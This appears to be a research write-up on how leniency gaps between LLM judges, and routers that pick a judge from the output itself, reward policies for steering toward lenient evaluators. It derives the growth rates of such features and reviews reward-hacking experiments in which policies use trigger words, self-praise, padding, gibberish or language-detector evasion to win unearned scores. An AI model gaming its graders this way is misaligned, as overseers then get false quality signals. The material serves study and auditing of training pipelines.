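LLM judges can all score the same stored outputs, and several recent papers had them do so, mainly to check that a benchmark's results didn't depend on the choice of judge. Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ShoppingComp*, tested AI shopping assistants by measuring the share of a shopper's requirements that the recommended products met. They repeated the assessment with three judges, whose scores (in per cent) were as follows:

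| Model assessed | Judge: Gemini-2.5-Pro | Judge: DeepSeek-v3.2 | Judge: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.25 | 41.12 | 54.19 |
| GPT-5 | 48.67 | 36.60 | 49.56 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.11 | 34.05 | 48.26 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order. But switching the judge from DeepSeek to GPT-5 raises every model's score by 13 to 14 points, while the best and worst models are only 6 to 7 points apart under any one judge. A model would therefore gain about twice as much from this switch as from improving from last place to first.

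DeepSeek, the strictest judge, was also the least accurate, as measured by agreement with people. Its verdicts matched theirs 68% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5 and 75.6% for Gemini. A developer who chose the strictest judge as a precaution would therefore have got less accurate verdicts.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different task. It describes a language model that simulates computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. Three judges scored the predictions of many models in seven kinds of environment. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest in all seven, but the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 means an identical order). The developers think the judges agreed because they could compare each prediction with the environment's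 real output, though this evidently didn't make them equally strict.

The developers chose GPT-5.2 because it was the best at telling real outputs from simulated ones, but that test doesn't measure how severe it is. Their training reward shows why an auditor should compare scores after any rescaling. The LLM judge's part of the reward runs from 5 to 25, while a checking program gives either 0 or 25, so the worst possible prediction would get 5 points from the judge and none from the program. The policy can't exploit this difference because the developers blend the two in fixed proportions, but it could if a router chose between them.

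#### Generosity and agreement on single answers

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer 420 questions and score one another's answers from 1 to 10, which produced 55,440 scores. They defined a judge's generosity as the average score it gave to the other models, and found that generosity differed markedly between judges. Models whose own answers scored lower tended to be more generous judges.

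Even this measure contains a small trace of the raw-average problem. Each judge skips its own answers, so a strong model judges a slightly weaker set of answers than a weak model does. With 12 models, a judge whose answers are one point better than average would see a set about 0.09 points worse. Margalit and colleagues also fitted a model that avoids this by estimating a separate effect for each answer and each judge:

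score = quality of the answer + leniency of the judge + error

Correcting for leniency in this way moved none of the 12 models by more than one place in the ranking. An auditor can use the same statistical model to compare more than two evaluators, or to fill in for a few missing scores.

Judges agreed much less on individual answers, with an average correlation of 0.61 between pairs of judges' scores for the same answers. Rankings of models average over hundreds of answers, so disagreements about single answers tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out this way in training, because each update depends on the scores of a handful of answers to one prompt.

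The study also found effects that could distort a measurement of leniency. Most models rated their own answers higher than other models did. The answer shown first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random, but the same model always wrote that answer, so the effect may partly reflect its style. An auditor should therefore hide the source of each answer, randomise the order if judges see several at once, and take extra care when a judge belongs to the same family as the policy.

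#### What the judge can see

Leniency also depends on the information a judge receives, and a judge can be highly consistent while measuring the wrong thing. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. An LLM judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time.

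The most revealing cases were forbidden actions, such as cancelling a reservation when company policy required a refusal. Two people labelled 120 conversations by hand and found 11 such cases. The LLM judge passed at least 10 of them because the conversations were polite and smooth. Giving it the policy document made no difference. A stronger judge passed six without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

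The same document left one judge as lenient as before and made another far too strict. An auditor should treat each combination of model, prompt and supporting material as a separate evaluator, and measure it again when any part changes. Measuring rare failures also requires larger samples. A judge that catches 11 out of 11 forbidden actions could plausibly miss up to a quarter of such actions in the long run.

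Some sets of judges agree more closely. On HyperBrowseComp, a benchmark with short factual answers, the judges' scores differed by less than one point. Judges have little room to differ in severity when they only check whether a short answer matches a known fact. Similarly, bank supervisors differed most on management, where they had the most discretion. But short answers don't guarantee a small gap, because the mathematical verifiers in the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite differed widely.

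### Why stable rankings do not protect training

For a benchmark, agreement on rankings is often enough, because one judge scores every model and its leniency raises or lowers all the scores together. A router can send competing answers to different judges, so differences in leniency can affect how those answers compare.

A strict judge might give a good answer 6 points and a weak one 4, while a lenient judge would give them 9 and 7. The judges agree on which answer is better. But if the router sends the good answer to the strict judge and the weak one to the lenient judge, the weak answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes answers like it more likely. Rank correlation between the judges can't detect this problem, even at 0.99, because it ignores how much higher one judge scores than the other.

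Subtracting each judge's measured leniency from its scores would solve the problem in this example, since the gap is 3 points for both answers. This correction would not work where the gap depends on the quality of the work, as on MATH-500.

The correction must also be based on the evaluators' scores for the same outputs. In the earlier example with evaluators A and B, a weak answer gains 20 percentage points in expected score by moving from A to B. If a developer instead subtracted each evaluator's average score in the training logs, A's scores would fall by 74 points and B's by 45, so the gain from moving to B would rise from 20 points to 49.

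## Calculating how strongly training rewards steering

A leniency gap between evaluators affects training only to the extent that outputs can change which evaluator scores them. An auditor who has measured the gap and how much outputs affect the choice of evaluator can calculate how much extra reward a steering feature earns, and estimate how quickly the feature would spread through a policy's outputs.

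### The pressure formula

Suppose a router sends output *y* to evaluator *k* with probability ρₖ(y), and that evaluator gives it an average score of sₖ(y). The expected reward multiplies the two and adds up the results for all the evaluators:

expected reward = Σₖ ρₖ(y) · sₖ(y)

In the simplest case, each score is the quality of the work, q(y), plus a fixed amount of leniency, ℓₖ, that evaluator *k* adds to everything it scores. The routing probabilities sum to 1, so quality comes out of the sum:

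expected reward = q(y) + Σₖ ρₖ(y) · ℓₖ

With two evaluators, the difference in expected reward between outputs that have a steering feature and outputs that lack it is:

gain = (change in the chance of reaching the lenient evaluator) × (leniency gap) − (quality lost)

Suppose a strict evaluator passes 40% of a set of answers and a lenient one passes 70% of the same set. An answer without the feature has a 10% chance of going to the lenient evaluator, and an answer with it has a 90% chance. If the feature doesn't make the work worse, the expected pass rate is 0.43 without it and 0.67 with it, a gain of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

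Training would still favour the feature if it lowered the pass rate by 10 percentage points with either evaluator, because the gain would still be 0.14. The gain would reach zero only if the drop reached 24 points.

Leniency often depends on whether the work is right or wrong. When it does, the auditor should weight the gaps for right and wrong work by how common each is. This is why, in the mathematics pipeline, leaving out the box no longer raises the average reward once the policy is right about 85% of the time. A policy that could tell hard questions from easy ones would get the most reward by leaving out the box only on the hard ones.

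The quality term should be the average difference in quality between outputs with and without the feature, as the policy currently writes them. Training reinforces whole outputs, so at first it has the same effect on a feature that makes work worse as on one that merely tends to appear in bad work. Egashira and colleagues measured something close to this difference, which they call conditional advantage. They computed each output's advantage using a perfect verifier, then averaged it over the outputs that contained the trigger. A developer without a perfect verifier could use a reference panel's scores.

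A weaker link between feature and reward can remove the incentive. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy in those experiments did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. In the pressure formula, halving the change in routing halves the benefit but not the loss of quality, so a small net gain can become a net loss.

### Separating the route from the work

Research on causal incentives offers a general way to isolate the part of the gain that comes from steering. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can affect its own utility through that variable. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The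 designers want the system to use only the direct path.

In a training pipeline with output-dependent routing, the output affects the score directly, through the quality of the work, and indirectly, through the choice of evaluator. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes that an agent cannot cause an outcome if no causal path leads to it from the agent's decision. A router that reads only a fixed prompt removes the path from output to evaluator, so a difference in leniency between evaluators, however large, cannot create an incentive to steer.

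Everitt and colleagues also define a quantity that separates the two paths. In their example, it is the number of clicks an ordinary post would get from a user whose opinions a different post had shaped. In a pipeline, the equivalent is the score an ordinary answer would get from the evaluator that would have judged the version with the steering feature. In the worked example, changing the evaluator in this way raises the expected pass rate from 0.43 to 0.67 for the same answer. An auditor can calculate this quantity from stored outputs by running the router on the version with the steering feature and the evaluators on the ordinary answer.

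*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies this reasoning to things that are easy to influence but hard to specify a reward for, which it calls "delicate". It proposes removing the agent's incentive to control them instead of searching for a better reward. The choice of evaluator is delicate in this sense, since few developers could write a reward for "reached the right evaluator". But removing the incentive is safe only if the agent's accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and a policy with no incentive to leave out the box may still sometimes forget to include it.

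### From gain to training steps

Causal diagrams show whether an incentive can exist but not how fast training would act on it. The simplest estimate treats the policy as choosing between two kinds of output, with and without the feature, and applies a natural-gradient update. This update measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities, whereas an ordinary gradient update measures it by the change in the parameters.

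A language model turns numbers called logits into probabilities, and a higher logit means a more likely output. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, when each choice has its own logit, a natural-gradient step adds the step size times the advantage to that logit. (There is a further factor for rewards that arrive over several decisions, which equals 1 when the whole answer is one decision.) If a share *p* of outputs has the feature, the advantage is (1 − p) × gain for those outputs and −p × gain for the rest. These differ by exactly the gain, whatever the value of *p*. Every step therefore raises the log odds of the feature, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount:

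increase in log odds per step = step size × gain

As the feature goes from 5% to 95% of outputs, its log odds rise by 5.89, from −2.94 to 2.94. Each step adds 0.024 to the log odds (a step size of 0.1 times a gain of 0.24), so the rise takes about 245 steps. The feature reaches 15% of outputs after 50 steps, 37% after 100, 66% after 150 and 86% after 200.

Over the same period the pass rate rises from 0.442 to 0.658, although the work does not improve. On a chart of training reward, this would look like a policy that learns slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

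| Chance of lenient evaluator, without and with the feature | Quality lost | Gain | Steps from 5% to 95% of outputs | Pass rate, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | None | 0.24 | About 245 | 0.442 and 0.658 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.14 | About 420 | 0.437 and 0.563 |
| 10% and 20% | None | 0.03 | About 1,960 | 0.432 and 0.459 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.24 | 0 | No change | 0.430 and 0.430 |

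The second row is the most worrying for a developer because the pass rate rises by almost 13 percentage points while the true quality of the work falls by 9. In the third row, the router lets the feature raise the chance of reaching the lenient evaluator only from 10% to 20%. The feature then takes eight times as long to spread, even though the evaluators differ by the same amount.

Biologists use the same curve to describe natural selection. In the replicator equation, a type grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. Here, fitness is expected reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the match between this equation and natural-gradient updates. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient updates only approximate the equation.

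### Why real runs will take a different number of steps

The difference between the two kinds of update matters most for rare features. According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), an ordinary update changes a sampled output's logit by the step size times the output's advantage times one minus its probability. A rare feature gets a large update whenever the policy produces it, but this seldom happens, so its average update is small.

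*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting speed for GRPO. Its model divides answers into good and bad, but the mathematics also applies to answers with and without a steering feature. Each step raises the log odds by the step size times the gain times p(1 − p), before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the worked example, an ordinary update would therefore take about 2,070 steps to raise the feature from 5% to 95% of outputs, compared with 245 for a natural-gradient update. If the feature started at 1%, reaching 5% would take about 3,470 steps with an ordinary update and about 70 with a natural-gradient update. A steering feature could therefore stay rare for most of a run and then spread quickly.

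Actual training falls somewhere between these two cases. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO follows the faster natural-gradient path when each update includes a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Real models also share parameters between prompts and use optimisers that rescale each update. The step counts are therefore more useful for comparing two routers or two features than for predicting when steering will appear in a particular run. In both cases, doubling the gain halves the number of steps if the starting share and step size stay the same.

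GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which speeds up learning. Pass-or-fail scores with an average near one half have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so GRPO roughly doubles the gain in the worked example, and a natural-gradient update would need about 120 steps instead of 245. When nearly every answer to a question fails, the standard deviation is smaller and GRPO magnifies score differences more. Small groups limit this effect because a group in which every answer fails produces no update.

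Sampling adds randomness. If 5% of outputs have the feature, about a third of groups of eight will contain one. At 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred will. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift, in which chance makes a gene more or less common in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. A feature with a gain of only 0.03 could disappear by chance while it is still rare, or become common sooner than expected from its gain.

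Many pipelines also penalise the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. This sets a limit on steering as well as slowing it down. If the reward is the score minus a penalty weight times the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), the log odds of the feature settle at:

starting log odds + gain ÷ penalty weight

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a feature with a gain of 0.24 would rise from 5% of outputs and level off at 37%, while one with a gain of 0.03 would level off below 7%. With a weight of 0.01, the first would appear in virtually all outputs and the second in about half. The penalty holds back real improvements in the same way, so a developer who raised it to prevent steering would also reduce how much the model learns.

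### When every answer meets the same evaluator

If the router reads only a prompt that the policy did not write, the first term of the gain is zero. The chosen evaluator's constant leniency also cancels, because each answer to the prompt scores q + ℓ with the same ℓ, and GRPO subtracts the group's average.

The same holds for pass-or-fail verdicts, except that the choice of evaluator still affects how fast the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi write an evaluator's expected verdict as its false positive rate, plus *J* if the answer is correct. *J*, known as Youden's index, is the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Subtracting the group average removes the false positive rate, but *J* still multiplies the difference between right and wrong answers. On MATH-500, *J* is 0.896 for the program and 0.502 for the language model. A developer who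 sends some prompts to the program and the rest to the language model removes the reward for steering, but the policy will learn more slowly from the prompts that go to the language model.

When a policy learns to send its answers to the language model, it also weakens the training signal for improving its mathematics, an effect that the gain leaves out. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving *J* roughly doubles the number of steps needed for the same improvement. By that estimate, moving every answer from the program to the language model would make learning take about 1.8 times as long.

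Rad and colleagues tested part of this theory by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while adding random errors to the verdicts. As they predicted, accuracy improved when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that as long as *J* stays above zero, errors change how fast the model learns but not its final result. That conclusion depends on the errors being random. Steering makes errors more common by changing which evaluator judges the policy's answers, so an average *J* measured before training can be too high.

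Cancellation removes an evaluator's general leniency but not its preference for a particular feature. If a single evaluator that favours long answers judges the whole group, it will still score the long ones higher. Cancellation also depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. If an algorithm instead subtracts the average score of a whole batch, answers to prompts with a lenient evaluator will tend to get positive advantages. These extra advantages make the updates noisier, but they don't teach the policy to steer because they don't depend on what the answer contains.

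### Pairwise training: taste instead of level

In pairwise training, too, a reward model's overall tendency to score high or low cancels out. Its preference between two equally good answers is what matters. Nguyen et al. and Wu and Lu both build their training pairs from the order of the scores, so the size of the gap between the scores makes no difference.

With the same two reward models, routing alone can determine whether training makes a feature more or less common. In a version of the earlier example, the two answers in each pair are equally good, but only one has a certain feature. Reward model A prefers the answer with the feature 70% of the time, and reward model B prefers it 40% of the time. If the router reads only the prompt and sends 10% of pairs to A, the feature wins 43% of the time and training makes it less common. If the router reads the answers and sends 90% of these mixed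 pairs to A, the feature wins 67% of the time and training makes it more common.

The size of the effect depends on a DPO setting called β, which controls how closely the policy stays to its frozen reference copy. If training runs until the loss on these pairs stops falling, the log odds of the feature change by:

ln(win rate ÷ loss rate) ÷ β

With β at 0.1, a feature that starts in 5% of outputs would end up in about 98% of them at a win rate of 67%, and in about 0.3% at a win rate of 43%. Nguyen and colleagues' policies could move further, because each round of training used the previous round's model as its reference. Wu and Lu say the usual choice is to keep the original model as the reference.

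All this assumes that the same reward model judges both answers in a pair. Some code might instead send each answer to an evaluator separately and pair the stored scores later. The evaluators' levels would then matter again. With the pass rates from the first example, only the answer with the feature would pass in 38% of pairs, and only the other answer would pass in 14%. The answer with the feature would win 73% of the pairs that had a winner, even though the answers were equally good and no evaluator rewarded the feature itself.

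### How a router can drift towards agreement

A router that learns during training can become more lenient even if the policy never steers. LASeR and BayesianRouter both favour reward models that produce a low DPO loss, and the loss formula shows how strongly this favours reward models that agree with the policy.

For a given pair, let *m* be the policy's lean. This is how much more strongly the policy favours one answer over the other than the reference copy does, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by β. If the reward model picks the answer that the policy leans towards, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If it picks the other answer, the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ). The second is larger by exactly *m*. The router's expected payoff from a reward model is therefore:

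payoff = −ln(1 + eᵐ) + m × (chance that the reward model agrees with the policy)

The first term is the same for every reward model, so the router gets the highest reward by choosing the one that agrees with the policy most often. The advantage of agreement grows as the policy's preferences get stronger. Suppose one reward model agrees 80% of the time and another 60%. Their average losses are 0.57 and 0.67 with a lean of 0.5, and 0.53 and 0.93 with a lean of 2.

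This can be self-reinforcing. At the start of training, the policy and the reference copy are identical, so the lean is zero and both choices give the same loss. Once a reward model has ranked some pairs, the policy begins to lean towards that model's preferences, which lowers the loss the next time the router chooses it. LASeR strengthens this effect by calculating the loss after the policy has trained on the batch, so a reward model gets credit for preferences that the policy has just learned. A reward model whose preferences are easy to learn, such as a preference for longer answers, would do well under this rule whether or not those preferences were sound.

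For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which is low when the policy already assigned the preferred answer a high probability. This favours reward models that agree with the policy, starting from the first batch. If a policy often pads its answers with repetition, a reward model that accepts padding will usually choose answers to which the policy assigns high probability, while one that penalises padding will often choose answers with low probability. The router would then learn to avoid the reward model that could have corrected the padding.

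This drift is an inference from the loss formulas, and neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Wu and Lu report observing it. Several things could prevent it. If the policy is mostly right, agreement with it is a reasonable sign of accuracy. Routers also keep trying other reward models, and LASeR replaces the reference copy after each round, which resets the lean to zero.

Wu and Lu provide some evidence that the loss is a useful signal. They replayed 2,939 pairs of answers with known human preferences and counted how often the reward model their router chose agreed with the human preference. With a router that learned only from the loss, it agreed 85.7% of the time, about one point better than choosing reward models at random. A router that relied only on its training before the run scored 87.9%, and one that combined the two scored 88.2%, so adding the loss helped only slightly. The test can't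 rule out drift, because the answers came from a fixed dataset, and drift would arise when the router learns from pairs shaped by the policy's own habits.

### Delayed incentives and selection between runs

An output that made the router more lenient would help later outputs, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for that. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how reliable this kind of protection is. They say an incentive is "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". A learner "pursues" an incentive if it adopts the behaviour.

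In one of their tests, an agent plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to learn only from its immediate reward, so it should never learn to cooperate. With a standard learning algorithm, it almost never did.

Adding population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, changed the result. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores at selection time, so they survived and spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each agent learned only from its immediate reward. Another common algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs without selection between agents, because an agent that had just cooperated was likely to cooperate again, and it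 credited its current move with the reward from the previous one.

Developers of language models also select between runs. A team might train several policies, each with its own learning router, and continue with the one that has the highest reward. That choice would give an advantage to a policy whose router had drifted towards lenient reward models, even if no update gave credit for influencing the router. Examining the training algorithm alone would not reveal this incentive, because it comes from the team's choice of run. The team could remove the advantage by comparing the runs on scores from a reference panel.

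Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, context swapping, which moved agents between copies of the environment so that each agent's investment in the future benefited another agent. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the simple tests, apart from some small populations where it stayed as high as 20%. It didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, so a test on weak models could have missed it.

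## What training runs have shown

No published experiment appears to have tested steering directly. Such a test would route a policy's outputs between evaluators known to differ in leniency and measure whether the outputs change to reach the more lenient one. Wu and Lu came close by training policies with a router that reads the answers, but they did not look for steering. They also tested only DPO-style training, not methods such as PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the scores themselves. With those methods, it would matter more if one reward model generally gave higher scores than another.

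Other experiments, designed to study reward hacking, give indirect evidence. Researchers have built several evaluators that grade an answer more leniently when it has a certain feature, such as a particular word. Such an evaluator gives the policy the same rewards as a router that sends those answers to a more lenient evaluator, so the results show what training does when a feature of an answer makes its grading more lenient. They are weaker evidence about real pipelines, because the researchers chose the feature and usually made the leniency extreme.

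### Verifiers that relax for one word

Egashira and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task whose answers a program can check exactly. Each run lasted 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each of 64 problems per step. In each run, the researchers altered the exact verifier in one way and used the original to track true accuracy. They tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

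| Verifier used in training | Equivalent routing | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | One exact evaluator | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Also accepts half of wrong answers, at random | Half of answers, picked at random, go to an evaluator that accepts everything | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Answers with the word go to an evaluator that accepts everything | 64.3 | 54.3 |
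| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | The same, for a different word | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rejects any answer containing a common formula marker | Answers with the marker go to an evaluator that rejects everything | 85.2 | 93.0 |

In the third row, an evaluator that accepted everything did little harm when it received half of the answers at random, because nothing in an answer could improve its chance of reaching that evaluator. In the fifth row, where the word "python" guaranteed acceptance, the policy lost almost all its arithmetic ability, falling from about 20% at the start to 0.6%. The 85.6% in the third row comes from a separate run.

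The last row shows the reverse, a policy escaping a strict evaluator. The policy first learned to avoid the formula marker, then learned arithmetic almost as well as a policy trained with the exact verifier. In a harsher version of this, the verifier rejected answers in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. The rejection rate fell quickly once Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to mislead the language detector, and accuracy rose after a delay. In a routed pipeline, OLMo's method would amount to fooling the router, so testing only the evaluators would miss it.

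The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. But several runs showed no exploitation, or much less:

- An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training. Its accuracy rose as it would have with the exact verifier, even though the word would have guaranteed full marks.
- When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, most policies exploited it only partly, and fewer than 30% of their wrong answers earned credit. Exploitation was greater when the range was wide or close to the policy's usual length.
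- When "python" brought automatic acceptance only half the time, the policy ignored it and learned almost normally. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

The last result has a simple explanation, which Egashira and colleagues do not give. An answer that contains "python" and an arbitrary number is nearly always wrong, so it earns an average of 1, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how often the word works. Real arithmetic earns about 0.2 at the start and can reach about 0.86, so it can overtake 0.5 fairly early and 0.8 later, but never 1.

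By the same reasoning, real evaluators are less likely to cause a complete collapse. In the MATH-500 comparison, a policy that abandoned mathematics to be judged by the language model would earn only 0.336 per answer. But a policy could still gain by changing its format while continuing to do the mathematics.

Training can also reinforce a harmful feature if it is common enough. Egashira and colleagues tested two three-word phrases that were associated with slightly worse answers, to about the same degree. One appeared in 5.9% of answers at the start, and the policy learned to answer without it and reached 89% accuracy. The other appeared in 12.8%, and the policy came to repeat it endlessly while its accuracy fell to 2%.

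The leniency gaps in these experiments are extreme, but gaps between real evaluators can also be large. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) asked LLM judges to score the same 1,920 computer programs under a strict and a lenient instruction that differed by one word. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under the strict instruction and accepted far too many under the lenient one. On competition mathematics, a judge overstated accuracy by 14 percentage points with the strict instruction and 29 with the lenient one. This experiment selected among finished answers and did not train a policy.

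### Adding a fixed bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a more moderate form of leniency in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two sets of open-ended tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (answering medical questions). An LLM judge scored each answer, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. This matches the simplest case of the pressure formula, in which the leniency gap is fixed.

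The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the table, the onset is the step at which the bonus was clearly inflating scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
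|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A set structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Phrases of blessing | Not given | None during the run |
| HealthBench | A set structure | Not given | None during the run |

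Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a feature sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' results, but it is based on six runs, and the two lowest ratios both come from self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the delay. The researchers suggest that the two runs without exploitation involved tasks where the features were too rare, and that longer training might have changed the result.

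Self-praise was harmful even though it started late. The policy that learned it on HealthBench scored 36.1 on the benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. Self-praise can also arise without an added bonus. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained against a rubric increasingly claimed that its responses met the criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing.

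The size of the bonus mattered less than the pressure formula suggests. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made the feature start spreading earlier but barely changed how fast it spread afterwards. The set structure, for example, took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues attribute its slow spread to the structure's difficulty, since the model produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked directly.

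GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also help explain this. Suppose quality scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a quarter of the answers have the feature. Raising the feature's bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 then increases the difference in advantage between answers with and without it only from 1.8 to 2.3. Once a leniency gap exceeds the ordinary variation in scores, widening it adds little to the difference in advantage. An auditor using GRPO should therefore compare the gap with the spread of scores within a group, because a gap that is small on the full scale may be large relative to that spread.

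In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, models explained access-control decisions, and a program could calculate exactly which reasons mattered. One flawed verifier ignored irrelevant reasons when scoring, so the policy padded its explanations with them. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact verifier, quality rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Verifiers that made errors but mostly ranked explanations correctly, including an LLM judge, did no harm.

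A test of the verifiers before training predicted the type of outcome, but the size of the damage did not replicate across setups. The reassuring part of this result does not apply when a model's output affects which evaluator judges it, because correct ranking by each evaluator is then not enough.

### Predicting which weakness a policy finds

The product that Lyu and colleagues used to predict exploitation is called the exposure score. It estimates how many rewarded examples of a pattern a policy will produce in each training step:

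exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

One of their checks closely resembles the pipeline with boxed and unboxed answers. They built a judge that accepted every unboxed answer, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. But this was a single check of the experimental setup, and the judge was far more lenient than the language model in the MATH-500 comparison.

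The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 256 answers per step. Lyu and colleagues measured how well several scores separated patterns that policies exploited from those they didn't. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 0.847 for the pattern's initial frequency alone. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of only 0.379, so more accurate judges were, if anything, more open to exploitation.

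Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four, they blocked one pattern and predicted which other pattern the policy would exploit first, and they were right three times. In the other six, they planted two patterns, one more common and the other accepted more often, and were right every time. For all nine correct predictions, exploitation began within the predicted period.

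No policy in the main runs exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. To apply this to steering, suppose a policy solves a sixth of its problems, as Lyu and colleagues' model did on hard ones, and leaves out the box in 5% of its answers. With 256 answers per step and the MATH-500 error rates, about 3.6 wrong, unboxed answers per step would earn full marks. That is above 1.92, but the threshold for exploitation may differ for other models and training settings.

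GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average answer in the group, a condition that exposure leaves out. In the one wrong prediction, the judge accepted the expected pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers in general 26% of the time. The pattern therefore had almost no advantage, and it did not spread. In the mathematics example, the language model accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, while the average answer would pass only about 16% of the time, so GRPO would still reinforce leaving out the box.

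This condition also helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, policies exploited the judge seven times on hard problems and never on easy ones. Judges accepted only about a fifth of answers to the hard problems, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on easy problems.

In three of the four runs where the more common of two planted patterns became dominant first, the pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. A steering policy might similarly settle on one lenient evaluator and then move to a more lenient one.

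Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns and in none of the runs without planting. One judge, xVerify, almost never accepted the patterns, and no policy exploited it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed. Because chance affects the outcome, one clean run is weak evidence that a pipeline is safe. They also describe a case where faulty software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

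### Steering past a strict rule, or fooling the second evaluator?

Huang and colleagues provide evidence from a pipeline with two evaluators, a strict rule-based program and a language model that re-examines the answers the program rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with this rule-then-model cascade, keeping the program the same and changing the language model. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored the answers to 1,000 training problems as a reference. In a separate test, GPT-4o's verdicts had closely matched those of two people.

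Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one second-stage verifier to recognise correct answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. With this verifier, the training reward rose sharply at about iteration 450, and the reference reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. The training and reference rewards also diverged on two other datasets, at about step 400 on one of mathematics and about step 200 on one of general science.

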